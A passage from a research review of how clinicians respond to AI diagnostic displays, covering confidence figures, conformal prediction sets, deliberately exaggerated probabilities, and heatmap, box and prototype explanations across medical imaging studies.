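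*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* comes closer to such a test, because clinicians first saw the AI's diagnoses without its certainty. Their confidence in their own diagnoses averaged 7.54 when the AI was confident and 7.47 when it was uncertain. Once the display included the AI's certainty and an explanation, the averages were 7.82 and 7.69. The gap grew by only 0.06 points, and the explanations may account for some of that increase.

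*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each and found only two that tested the effect of displaying the AI's certainty. One, a chest X-ray trial with 220 physicians, also varied the explanations. The other, by Knoery and colleagues (2019), examined the diagnosis of heart attacks from electrocardiograms. Displaying certainty improved clinicians' performance overall in that study, but performance fell when the algorithm appeared highly certain, which Jackson and colleagues interpret as possible automation bias.

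### Uncertainty maps, verbal labels and withheld output

A display can also show where in an image the AI is unsure. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026) used an AI that outlines infected areas on MRI scans of the spine. They ran the AI repeatedly on each scan, switching off random parts of its network each time, and coloured the areas where the combined predictions were least certain. Nine physicians each rated 30 outlines, half of them with this map. The researchers had chosen ten outlines of high quality, ten of medium and ten of low.

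With the map, average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale, and review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. The physicians also rated the outlines higher (3.7 against 3.4), although the outlines were the same. A map that helped physicians tell good outlines from bad would raise trust in the good ones and lower it in the bad ones. Duan and colleagues report only averages, so the physicians may have trusted the bad outlines more as well. The map highlighted the faulty area in four of the five worst outlines, but the study does not show whether the physicians noticed.

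One of four clinicians interviewed for *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging* (2021) suggested labels such as "highly confident", "cautionary" and "uncertain" instead of percentages such as 83% or 87%. Such labels are quick to read, but a clinician who sees "cautionary" can't tell whether the probability is 60% or 85%, so they can't properly combine the AI's output with their own estimate.

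Two of the clinicians suggested hiding low-confidence predictions in some situations. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) proposes something similar for models that rate their own confidence from 1 to 10, with an example cut-off of 6. Agarwal and colleagues' finding that mid-range outputs made radiologists less accurate supports the idea. However, *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, a simulation without human readers, found that withholding output was better only when the human was more accurate than the software. When the software was more accurate, it was better to show everything.

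### Right and wrong advice counted separately

Clinicians could use help deciding when to trust an AI. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, ten physicians judged whether to trust the software in each case, and 61.5% of their 200 judgements were correct. Their diagnoses were right 41.5% of the time, compared with 46% for ten physicians in a control group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The study did not vary displayed confidence.

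*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, a clinical study of genetic syndromes that affect the face, measured the effects of correct and incorrect AI predictions separately. Correct predictions helped participants fix their mistakes, while incorrect ones either had no significant effect or misled them. The researchers suspect that the displayed probabilities made the incorrect predictions more persuasive, but they did not test the same predictions without probabilities.

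The available evidence comparing AI answers shown with and without probabilities comes from lay participants. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave people logic questions from the LSAT, a law school admission test, along with AI answers that were right six times out of ten. One group of 20 saw only the AI's answer, and another also saw its probability for each option.

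| | Followed right advice | Corrected wrong advice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

People who saw probabilities followed right advice 7.5 points less often and corrected wrong advice 7.5 points more often. One would expect this if the probabilities simply made people more sceptical. The groups were small, though, so the differences could be due to chance.

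The probabilities can contain information that people don't use. In another experiment, lay participants who saw the AI's probabilities while solving visual puzzles were right 60.5% of the time. Cohen and colleagues calculated afterwards that accuracy would have been 69.5% if software had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top two probabilities were far apart and kept the participant's answer otherwise.

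An AI's stated confidence matters most when the AI and the person disagree, but it may be least informative then. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players who worked with several AI systems. When players and AI disagreed, choosing between their answers by the AI's stated confidence was little better than guessing. For example, when asked for the element halfway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one system wrongly answered carbon with 93% confidence, while another correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. A confidence figure can therefore look reliable across all cases but fail in those where it could change a decision.

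There is some evidence that clinicians agree with an AI less when it displays low confidence, but hardly any that confidence figures help them tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Knoery and colleagues' result is the most encouraging because performance improved overall, but even in that study high certainty seemed to do harm.

### Prediction sets

Conformal prediction replaces the confidence figure with a list of possible diagnoses, called a prediction set. Across cases, these lists contain the true diagnosis at a rate the user chooses in advance, such as 90%. A long list indicates high uncertainty.

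To build the lists, developers collect past cases with known diagnoses and look up the probability the AI gave the true diagnosis in each. Suppose they have 19 cases, and the two lowest probabilities are 4% and 11%. If a new patient comes from the same population, the AI's probability for their true diagnosis is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 20th when added to the other 19, so it has a 2 in 20 chance of falling below 11%. A list of every diagnosis with a probability of at least 11% will therefore contain the true one about 90% of the time.

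The lesion at the start of this reference had probabilities of 62% for melanoma, 24% for a mole, 9% for benign keratosis and 3% or less for everything else.

| Chosen rate | Cut-off | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11% | Melanoma, mole |
| 95% | 4% | Melanoma, mole, benign keratosis |
| 100% | None | All seven diagnoses |

Greater certainty that the list contains the correct diagnosis requires a longer list, and 100% certainty requires listing every possible diagnosis, which is useless. *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* studied cancer detection in prostate tissue, where there are only two possible diagnoses, so the list can contain either one, both or neither.

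The chosen rate is an average over patients. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) goes too far when it interprets an example 95% set containing diseases B and D as a 95% probability that the patient has one of them. If 90 of 100 lesions are moles and 10 are melanomas, a method that includes the true diagnosis for every mole but for only five of the melanomas still achieves 95%. Developers can prevent this by setting a separate cut-off for each diagnosis, but they need enough past cases of the rare diagnoses.

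It is also unclear how a clinician should use the list. According to *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025), the theory doesn't determine the best way to use a prediction set, whereas a calibrated probability can be used directly in a decision. A set such as "melanoma or mole" could mean a 15% or an 80% chance of melanoma, and the case for a biopsy is much stronger at 80%. Sets are more useful for ruling out diagnoses. *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging* suggests using them for suspected stroke, where doctors must rule out bleeding in the brain before they give a drug that dissolves clots.

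In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), lay participants were more accurate on three tasks with conformal sets than with lists of a fixed length. Both displays offered alternatives, so the advantage probably came from conformal sets being larger when the AI is less certain. Participants did not always decide faster with conformal sets than with no assistance.

Vazquez and Facelli (2022), in *Conformal Prediction in Clinical Medical Sciences*, found 14 papers on clinical uses of conformal prediction, most of them written without input from practising clinicians. More recently, *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared prediction sets for abnormal cervical cells with several experts' labels for each image. The sets reliably contained the true diagnosis, but they often included others that the experts considered unlikely. Clinicians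 who regularly see implausible diagnoses in a set may stop reading it.

### Exaggerating the probability

If people give an AI's probabilities too little weight, a designer could try to compensate by overstating them. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou tested this in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022). Their lay participants did the same four tasks as in Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez's first analysis, including dating paintings and recognizing cities. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants, and it was about 80% accurate and roughly calibrated.

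First, 246 people answered on a sliding scale, saw the advice and could then revise their answers. They did so only about half the time. Vodrahalli and colleagues trained a model to predict these revisions and used it to find how much to exaggerate the advice's confidence so that people's final answers would be best. The formula never changed which answer the advice favoured, but it raised the displayed confidence well above 50% even when the original confidence was low.

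The researchers then randomly assigned new participants to see either the honest or the exaggerated figures. Among British participants, exaggeration raised final accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on paintings and 1.7 on cities. The gain was statistically significant in the combined American and British results (p = 0.009).

These tasks favoured exaggerated confidence because the advice was much more accurate than the people receiving it. In the painting task, the advice was 90% accurate, compared with 64% for people on their own. In Vodrahalli and colleagues' simulations, the benefit of exaggeration fell from 3.1 points when the advice was 85% accurate to 0.7 points when it was 75% accurate. Radiologists are often closer to the AI in accuracy, so they have less to gain from following it more.

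They would also need a great deal of exaggeration. Suppose that disease and health are equally likely, and a radiologist's own reading favours neither. An unexaggerated display of 80% has log-odds of 1.39. With Agarwal and colleagues' estimate of b = 0.26, the radiologist moves only to log-odds of 0.26 × 1.39 = 0.36, or 59%. To bring the radiologist to 80%, the display would have to show 99.5%, which has log-odds of 1.39/0.26 = 5.33.

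| Honest probability | Radiologist's estimate after seeing it | Display needed for full effect |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 53% | 83% |
| 80% | 59% | 99.5% |
| 90% | 64% | 99.98% |

If a calibrated AI gives patients an 80% probability of disease, one in five of them does not have it, but a display of 99.5% implies one in 200. A radiologist who learns the outcomes of ten such patients has an 89% chance of finding at least one false alarm. That would be a good reason to discount the AI more, and the designer would then have to exaggerate further. Vodrahalli and colleagues assumed that people's responses stay the same over time. Exaggeration also hides useful differences, since 80% and 90% would both appear as 100% after rounding.

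No single exaggerated probability would suit every radiologist. After seeing a display of 99.5%, a radiologist with b = 0.60, the alternative estimate from Agarwal and colleagues' data, would move to 96%, and one who gave the display full weight would move to 99.5%. Both would be far too confident, because the diagnosis has an 80% chance of being right.

Exaggeration also makes it more harmful to overlook that the AI has read the same image as the clinician. In the earlier example of a shadow on an X-ray, a clinician who overlooked this stayed below the threshold for a follow-up only because they gave the AI output little weight. If exaggeration restored the output's full effect, their estimate would rise from 29% to 43%, and they would order a follow-up that the patient doesn't need.

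Finally, the display misinforms its users. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mislead users and is not suitable for practical use. Telling clinicians about the exaggeration may not solve the problem. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), a general experiment on human–AI collaboration, both overconfident and underconfident AI led to worse joint decisions. Helping participants recognize the miscalibration did not improve their decisions, and it made them distrust the AI's predictions even though these were as accurate as before.

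## Add-on studies: what a heatmap or box contributes beyond the prediction

Unlike a probability, a heatmap or box shows which part of the image led to the prediction, and researchers hope this will help clinicians notice when the AI is wrong. To measure what the explanation adds, an experiment has to compare the prediction alone with the same prediction plus the explanation. If the comparison is with no AI at all, any gains may come from the prediction rather than the explanation.

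The review by Ud Din and colleagues has this problem. It lists among the positive results a study in which neurosurgeons' accuracy rose from 82.5% unaided to 88.5% with AI and heatmaps. That study, *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation* (Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, 2024), also measured accuracy with the prediction alone, which was 87.7%. The prediction therefore accounts for 5.2 of the 6.0 percentage points gained, and the heatmap for 0.8.

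A visual explanation might help a clinician find an abnormality they had overlooked, or judge whether the AI's diagnosis is right. It might also raise their confidence or trust without making their diagnoses more accurate.

### How gradient heatmaps work

Gradient methods start from the score s_c that the network gives to one diagnosis c. For each pixel x_i, the software calculates the derivative ∂s_c/∂x_i, which measures how much the score would change if the pixel changed slightly. The map gives the strongest colour to the pixels with the largest derivatives. Suppose a network's melanoma score is 3 times the darkness of a lesion's edge plus 0.5 times the darkness of its centre. The derivatives are 3 and 0.5, so the map colours the edge six times as strongly as the centre.

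Real networks are more complex than this, and *Explainability of deep neural networks for MRI analysis of brain tumors* notes that plain gradient maps are noisy and can miss features that matter a great deal. For example, a score might rise with the darkness of the edge until the darkness reaches 1 and then stay flat. If the edge has a darkness of 3, it is responsible for the whole score, but changing its darkness slightly would not change the score, so the derivative is zero and the map leaves the edge blank.

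Wagner (2019) describes two refinements. Integrated Gradients averages the derivative along a path from a reference image, such as a blank one, to the patient's image, then multiplies that average by the total change. In the example, the derivative is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 after that, so its average is 1/3. The total change in darkness is 3, so the edge contributes 1, which is the entire score. SmoothGrad reduces the noise by adding random speckle to the image many times and averaging the resulting maps. DeepLIFT, a related method used in two of the studies below, compares the network's internal activity for the patient's image with its activity for a reference input.

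None of these calculations uses the patient's true diagnosis. The map shows what raised the score for the AI's diagnosis, whether or not it was correct. This can expose a mistake if the network relied on something obviously irrelevant, such as a hair across a mole. But if the irregular edge of a harmless mole leads the network to predict melanoma, the map colours that edge, just as it would for a real melanoma.

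Jin and colleagues' examples show that a sensible-looking map can be a poor guide to whether the prediction is correct. Neurosurgeons rated how closely each map matched their own judgement on a scale from 0 to 10, and the average was 6.1. One map for a correct prediction scored 3.1, while one for an incorrect prediction scored 6.7, although the researchers question the reference diagnosis for that scan. They had chosen SmoothGrad from 16 methods because it reflected the network's decisions most faithfully, so a badly chosen method is not the obvious explanation.

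A strange map is also hard to interpret, because the strangeness could come from either the network or the mapping method. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) used AI to detect arousals, brief disruptions of sleep that must by definition be visible in the brain's electrical activity. But their DeepLIFT summary ranked two breathing signals and the pulse as the most influential inputs. The network may have learned that disturbed breathing often accompanies arousals. However, the researchers had used random noise as the reference input, which they acknowledge can distort the results for some signals. A clinician can't tell from the chart which explanation is right.

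### Help in finding an abnormality

The clearest benefit comes from an experiment in which the advice was always correct. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, gave 222 physicians chest X-rays with written findings and a suggested diagnosis. Some X-rays also had an annotation marking where the abnormality was. The analysis covers six of the eight cases, because one X-ray was normal and a technical fault removed the annotation from another.

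With annotations, the accuracy of internal and emergency medicine physicians rose by 5.7 percentage points (p = 0.042). Radiologists' accuracy rose by 3.4 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). The difference between these gains could easily be due to chance, although it makes sense that people with less training in reading X-rays would need more help finding things on them. On the most difficult case, annotations seemed to help radiologists considerably too.

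It is less clear why the annotations helped. They may have drawn physicians' attention to something they had missed, or they may have made the written advice more convincing. Because all the advice was correct, either effect would have raised accuracy, and the experiment could not have detected harm from making wrong advice more convincing. Gaube and colleagues also labelled some of the advice as a radiologist's. Their model implies that annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 2.3 for that advice, but by only about 1.3 for advice labelled as AI. This difference was not significant either (p = 0.14), but it means the overall gain may misstate how much annotations would add to a diagnostic AI.

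A heatmap from a real neural network did worse in Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*. In this study, 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers looked for fractures and other abnormalities on X-rays of the arm and hand. Each assessed three examinations from a set of 21, seeing first the plain images, then a heatmap on each image, and finally the AI's diagnosis with a percentage confidence. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations, far worse than in laboratory tests.

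| Participants' accuracy | No AI | Heatmap | Diagnosis and confidence added |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examinations | 52.2% | 52.8% | 60.6% |
| AI right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| AI wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |
| Abnormality present | 62.7% | 58.5% | 70.3% |
| No abnormality | 47.8% | 48.6% | 53.4% |

The heatmap alone barely changed overall accuracy. In examinations with an abnormality, accuracy fell (p = 0.015), and students' accuracy fell the most, from 63.3% to 50.7%. One possible reason is that a heatmap without a diagnosis is ambiguous. A coloured patch on a wrist might mark an area that led the network to predict a fracture, or smooth bone that led it to predict none.

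The gain in the last column is harder to interpret, because some of it may come from seeing the same wrist from several angles. Participants gave their first two answers separately for each image, but judged the examination as a whole when they saw the AI's diagnosis. They had also just looked at all the images again. Many participants used a mobile phone, which may help to explain why accuracy was low throughout.

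In *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading* (2019), Sayres, Taly and colleagues had ten ophthalmologists grade 1,796 photographs for diabetic retinopathy, damage that diabetes does to the retina. The ophthalmologists worked unaided, with the AI's grades, or with the grades and a heatmap. According to a summary by Ophthalmology 360, they detected 79% of moderate or worse cases unaided, 88% with the grades, and 89% with both the grades and the heatmap.

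The heatmap improved accuracy in patients with retinopathy but reduced it in patients without the disease. The extra mistakes in patients without the disease must be overdiagnosis, since a healthy eye can't be graded too low. Specificity still stayed high in all three conditions. This is possible because calling a healthy eye mildly diseased is a grading error but not a false alarm when the threshold is moderate disease. Heatmaps may encourage these mistakes because the software can colour the most influential areas of any image, even a healthy one, and a doctor who looks closely at a coloured spot may find something to call a lesion.

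### Help in judging a diagnosis

The relevant area is seldom hard to find when a brain tumour is large. Jin and colleagues asked 35 Canadian neurosurgeons, 21 of them still in training, to tell glioblastoma, the most aggressive kind of glioma, from lower-grade gliomas on 25 MRI scans. For each scan, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's prediction and answered again, then saw a SmoothGrad heatmap and gave a final answer. The AI was right on 22 of the 25 scans, and the neurosurgeons knew how well it had performed in testing.

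Average accuracy was 87.7% without the heatmap and 88.5% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.35). The published counts of agreement and disagreement also show the results separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong.

| Correct answers | AI right (670 decisions) | AI wrong (89 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 576 (86.0%) | 50 (56.2%) |
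| Prediction shown | 612 (91.3%) | 42 (47.2%) |
| Heatmap added | 616 (91.9%) | 43 (48.3%) |

Wrong predictions led the neurosurgeons to abandon eight correct answers. After seeing the heatmap, they three times overrode a wrong prediction they had previously agreed with and twice switched to a wrong prediction, for a net recovery of one answer. A heatmap that helped them judge the AI's diagnosis should have brought back many of the eight.

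Ud Din and colleagues stress that 31% of the changes that followed the heatmap (4 of 13) were for the worse. After the prediction alone, 18% (8 of 44) were for the worse. With only 13 changes after the heatmap, the 95% confidence interval for the 31% runs from about 9% to 61%, so these figures are not evidence that heatmaps mislead doctors more than predictions do.

The neurosurgeons' comments help explain why the heatmaps made so little difference. Some found them useful for locating features that are easy to miss, but they wanted to know what a highlighted area was and why it mattered. One wondered whether a coloured patch marked dead tissue in the middle of the tumour, then rejected the idea because a larger area of dead tissue elsewhere had no colour. Another wanted to know why the map highlighted areas outside the tumour.

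*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* reports a similar result from a study that didn't show the displays in a fixed sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 31 medical geneticists to see the AI's probabilities alone or with a DeepLIFT heatmap and a chart of how much the eyes, nose and mouth contributed to the prediction. The geneticists looked at photographs of 18 children and chose one of five genetic syndromes or none, first unaided and then with the AI output. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was wrong on a third of them.

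| Change after seeing the AI output | Probabilities only (18 geneticists) | Heatmap and chart added (13 geneticists) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, AI right | +19.0 points | +14.6 points |
| Accuracy, AI wrong | −21.3 points | −20.5 points |
| Confidence, AI right | +0.30 | +0.41 |
| Confidence, AI wrong | −0.06 | −0.15 |

In both groups, wrong predictions turned about a fifth of answers from right to wrong, so the explanations gave no apparent protection. Across all the photographs, accuracy rose by 5.6 points with probabilities alone and 3.1 points with explanations, a difference that could be due to chance.

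A heatmap can contain a clue that clinicians don't use. In one photograph, the child had Kabuki syndrome, but the AI gave an 89.5% probability to 22q11.2 deletion syndrome. The heatmap highlighted the eyebrows, which can have a characteristic appearance in Kabuki syndrome, but an expert on the research team thought many clinicians might not know this. Accuracy on this photograph fell further in the group with heatmaps than in the group without.

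Other kinds of explanation have produced better results, though the evidence is weaker. Kraft and colleagues had eight professional sleep scorers mark arousals in overnight recordings with opaque or transparent AI assistance. The scorers had the assistance from the start or used it to check their finished scoring. When they used it as a check, their median performance in identifying individual arousals was about 30% better with the transparent version than with the opaque one.

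Besides a heatmap, the transparent version showed scorers a curve of the AI's confidence over time, the AI's cut-off for reporting an arousal, and the most likely starting point of each arousal. Any of these could have helped. For example, a scorer who sees that the confidence curve only just crosses the cut-off has a reason to doubt the suggestion.

A more basic problem with the comparison is that each condition used a different patient's recording. All eight scorers checked their work with transparent assistance on one recording and with opaque assistance on another. The AI alone found 95% of arousals on the first recording and 85% on the second. Kraft and colleagues randomized the order of the conditions, but that doesn't remove the difference between the patients. The 30% may therefore be due as much to the patients as to the displays.

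*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI that comes closer to what the neurosurgeons asked for. It was trained to recognize the features dermatologists use to tell melanomas from moles, and it names the ones it finds and marks where they are. Seventy-six dermatologists diagnosed 16 images with the AI's diagnosis alone, then the same images with explanations added. Their average accuracy, with melanomas and moles weighted equally, rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013).

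The gain amounts to roughly one more correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists. It was uneven, with 34 dermatologists improving, 20 getting worse and 22 staying the same. Still, this is the best evidence so far that an explanation can improve diagnosis beyond what a melanoma prediction achieves alone. It suggests that naming a feature may help more than colouring an area, since a dermatologist can check whether the named feature is there. Chanda and colleagues did not test this directly, because no group saw the marked areas without the text.

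### Reassurance

A clinician can feel surer of a diagnosis without being more likely to be right. In the earlier study of the same kind of AI, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, clinicians' confidence in their diagnoses and their trust in the AI rose when the display added explanations. The study included 116 clinicians, according to *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis*. Chanda and colleagues point out that such ratings are subjective and that clinicians may give the answers they think are expected. A general rise in confidence also doesn't show whether explanations help clinicians tell right predictions from wrong ones.

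The facial study offers some encouragement on this point. Explanations were associated with a larger rise in confidence when the AI was right and a larger fall when it was wrong. The differences are only about 0.1 points each on a scale from −2 to +2, and the researchers say a larger study would have to confirm them. If the pattern is real, it could matter more in a clinic than in the experiment, where the geneticists had to choose a diagnosis from a photograph and could only guess again if they were in doubt. In practice, they could look for more information about the patient before deciding.

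Annotations can also make physicians more accurate with little change in their confidence. In Gaube and colleagues' experiment, annotations improved some physicians' accuracy but changed physicians' confidence by only about 0.1 points on a seven-point scale. Physicians outside radiology, however, rated annotated advice as slightly better, by 0.24 points, even though all the advice was correct.

Facts about the AI's performance may reassure clinicians more than heatmaps do. Jin and colleagues asked the neurosurgeons to rate their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The average rose from 5.3 to 6.7 after they saw its test results, and was 6.6 after 25 scans with predictions and heatmaps. Their willingness to use the AI in their own practice rose from 4.1 to 5.1 after the test results, then fell to 4.6 after the scans, a change that was not statistically significant.

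In the radiography study, trust in the AI fell by 0.7 points on a five-point scale among both students and qualified radiographers. This was reasonable, since the AI was wrong on nine of 21 examinations. Despite this drop in trust, when the AI was wrong, their accuracy was still 4.8 points lower at the end than before they had seen any AI output.

### How the order of displays affects the results

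Most of these studies showed the displays in a fixed order, which can bias the result in either direction. The neurosurgeons in Jin and colleagues' study had already answered twice before they saw the heatmap. The researchers acknowledge that some may have been reluctant to change their minds again, which would make the heatmap look less useful than it is. If the neurosurgeons had seen the heatmap and prediction together, some might never have adopted the wrong predictions, while others might have adopted them more readily.

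When clinicians read all the images once with the prediction and then again with the explanation, the bias is more likely to favour the explanation. The dermatologists in Chanda and colleagues' study had already diagnosed all 16 images before they saw any explanations, so some of the 2.8-point gain may come from reading the images a second time.

The same doubt applies more strongly to *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*. Three radiologists read 912 CT images first without heatmaps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% and their reading time fell by about 25%, but one would expect both changes from reading the same images twice.

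Lack of practice can also put a new display at a disadvantage. In Sayres and colleagues' study, ophthalmologists got faster over time in every condition, but they sped up most with the heatmap. Clinicians probably need time to learn to read a heatmap, and an experiment that takes less than an hour may end before they have.

### Could the studies have detected a small gain?

A result that is not statistically significant can mean that a heatmap adds nothing or that the study was too small to detect an effect. The neurosurgery study had only 35 participants, but it was more informative than a study of that size might be because few answers changed. The heatmap led to nine changes for the better and four for the worse, a net gain of five correct answers out of 759. If the changes were independent, the plausible range for the net effect is from a loss of about 0.3 percentage points to a gain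 of about 1.6. This rules out a large benefit for heatmaps shown after the prediction, but not for heatmaps shown in another way.

The researchers had not planned the study to detect such small effects. They based its sample size on a pilot with six residents, in which the prediction had such a large effect that 13 participants seemed enough.

The facial study avoided the problem of order but was much less precise. Its published standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval from about 11 points worse with explanations to 6 points better, so it can't rule out a benefit as large as the one Gaube and colleagues found, or a harm nearly twice that size. An 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference with this design would require about 250 geneticists in each group, but the researchers invited only 124 in total.

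Studies in which each clinician uses both displays need fewer people, because differences in skill between clinicians cancel out. Chanda and colleagues' results imply that about 95 dermatologists would be needed for an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 2.8 points. With ten clinicians, the median in Ud Din and colleagues' review, a similar study could reliably detect only a gain of about 10 points or more. No add-on study here with a sound comparison found a gain that large. Ud Din and colleagues mention that coloured saliency maps did not improve the accuracy of 16 orthopaedic doctors who already had the AI's predictions, but a study of that size could easily have missed a gain of 3 or 4 points.

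Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight of the 51 studies they reviewed as at low risk of bias. They found just one that both randomized participants to separate groups and calculated in advance how many it needed, and its participants were not experts. A more convincing study would have each clinician read one set of images with the heatmap and a different set without it, in random order, with every image appearing equally often each way. It could probably recruit enough clinicians in dermatology, where Chanda and colleagues recruited 76 participants.

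## Factorial trials: explanations attached to right and wrong advice

An explanation can raise clinicians' average accuracy simply by making them agree with the AI more often, because most AI advice is right. Researchers can run a factorial trial, which varies both the explanation and the correctness of the advice, to test whether the explanation also helps clinicians reject wrong advice. The next table gives invented results for two explanations that look equally good when the AI is right.

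| | Accuracy when the AI is right | Accuracy when the AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 80% | 40% |
| Advice with explanation A | 88% | 32% |
| Advice with explanation B | 88% | 48% |

Explanation A makes clinicians agree more with the AI's advice, right or wrong, while explanation B helps them judge whether the advice is right. If the AI is right 90% of the time, average accuracy rises from 76% to 82.4% with A and to 84% with B, so a study that reports only averages would hardly show the difference. Studies that rely on an AI's natural mistakes often include too few mistakes to show it either. In Jin and colleagues' study, the AI was wrong on only three of 25 scans. In a factorial trial, the researchers decide in advance how much wrong advice clinicians get.

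### Boxes and prototype images on chest X-rays

The most detailed trial of this kind is the chest X-ray experiment with 220 physicians that Jackson and colleagues included in their review. Chien-Ming Huang, Paul Yi and colleagues recruited 132 radiologists and 88 internal or emergency medicine physicians. Three quarters of the participants were residents. Each participant diagnosed eight X-rays. For each one, they read a short clinical note, opened the image, and then saw a written diagnosis from a tool called ChestAId, which they could accept, edit or reject.

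Radiologists had prepared the advice that was presented as coming from an AI called ChestAId. Each physician got right advice on six cases and wrong advice on two, assigned at random. Some physicians saw a box around the region that supposedly led to the diagnosis. Others saw a prototype image, a typical X-ray of the advised diagnosis, with a note that the AI had found it similar to the patient's X-ray. All advice came with a confidence figure that the researchers chose at random between 65% and 94%.

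| Physicians' accuracy | Boxes | Prototype images |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice | 92.8% (541 of 583) | 85.3% (617 of 723) |
| Wrong advice | 23.6% (45 of 191) | 26.1% (62 of 238) |

Whether the advice was right affected accuracy far more than the type of explanation did. Accuracy was 69 points lower with wrong advice than with right advice in the box group, and 59 points lower in the prototype group. Physicians did not record a diagnosis before seeing the advice, so we cannot tell how many would have been right without it. The trial also had no group that saw advice without an explanation, so the 7.5-point advantage of boxes over prototypes when the advice was right could mean that boxes raised accuracy, that prototypes lowered it, or both.

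Two of the eight cases account for about 60% of that advantage. When the advice was right, physicians identified a hiatus hernia (part of the stomach pushed up into the chest) 97% of the time with a box and 80% with a prototype. For a rib fracture, the figures were 64% and 46%. A rib fracture can be small and easy to miss, and a box, unlike a picture of another patient's fracture, shows where to look.

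When the advice was wrong, accuracy was 2.5 percentage points lower with boxes, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.39). The plausible range is from about 11 points worse with boxes to 6 points better, so the trial does not rule out serious harm. The paper's table gives standard errors of about 1 point for accuracy in each group, but the correct figures are about 3 points. The published figures match a calculation that uses all 1,735 readings instead of the 191 or 238 in each group.

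Even so, boxes probably did more than make physicians agree with any advice more often. When the advice was right, boxes multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by about 2.4. If they had only increased agreement, they would probably have divided the odds by a similar amount when the advice was wrong. Instead, they divided the odds by an estimated 1.3, with an upper limit of about 2.1 implied by the p-value. This comparison is rough because a physician who rejects wrong advice can still choose another wrong diagnosis.

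### Quick agreement

The researchers also devised a measure called simple trust, which they describe as reliance without verification. It is roughly the percentage agreement between a physician's final diagnosis and the advice, divided by the seconds the physician spent considering the advice. Quick agreement gives a high positive score, quick disagreement a strongly negative one, and slow decisions of either kind a score near zero.

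Simple trust was higher with boxes than with prototypes, by 1.37 when the advice was right and by 1.32 when it was wrong. In the Radiological Society of North America article *AI influences diagnostic decisions*, Yi says physicians tended to trust the diagnosis more quickly with boxes, whether or not it was accurate. The researchers warn that boxes may therefore increase over-reliance.

The measure can't establish this, because it mixes agreement with speed. Physicians spent an average of 19.6 seconds on wrong advice with a box and 23.5 seconds with a prototype, which adds a second X-ray and a text to look at. A physician who fully accepted the advice after these times would score about 5.1 with the box and 4.3 with the prototype, although the agreement is identical. The accuracy figures are better evidence on over-reliance, and they show no clear difference.

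Neither explanation detectably changed how useful physicians found the advice or how confident they were in their diagnoses. A survey of their opinions would therefore not have revealed the 7.5-point difference in accuracy.

### Stated confidence and expertise

When the advice was right, the advantage of boxes over prototypes depended on the stated confidence and the physician's specialty. For physicians outside radiology, boxes multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by about 5 when the stated confidence was at least 80%, but made no detectable difference below that. For radiologists, boxes multiplied the odds by about 3 when the stated confidence was below 80%, but the advantage was not statistically significant at higher levels.

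The researchers suggest that high-confidence boxes are especially persuasive to non-specialists, and that radiologists are especially sceptical of low-confidence prototypes. But they also varied the explanations with confidence, to imitate a realistic AI. High-confidence advice came with a tighter box or a more typical prototype, and low-confidence advice with a looser box or a subtler prototype. Non-specialists may have needed the tighter box to find the abnormality, regardless of the confidence percentage beside it. Perhaps radiologists could manage with a loose box but found a subtle prototype unconvincing.

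The trial also made wrong advice as likely as right advice to carry a confidence figure of 90%, so physicians could not have used the figure to spot mistakes. It shows how confidence can change the effect of an explanation, but not whether a confidence figure that matched the advice's accuracy would help.

### When the cost of wrong advice changes the choice

A hospital choosing between boxes and prototypes would need to combine the results for right and wrong advice. If the AI is right with probability q, then

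expected accuracy = q × accuracy with right advice + (1 − q) × accuracy with wrong advice

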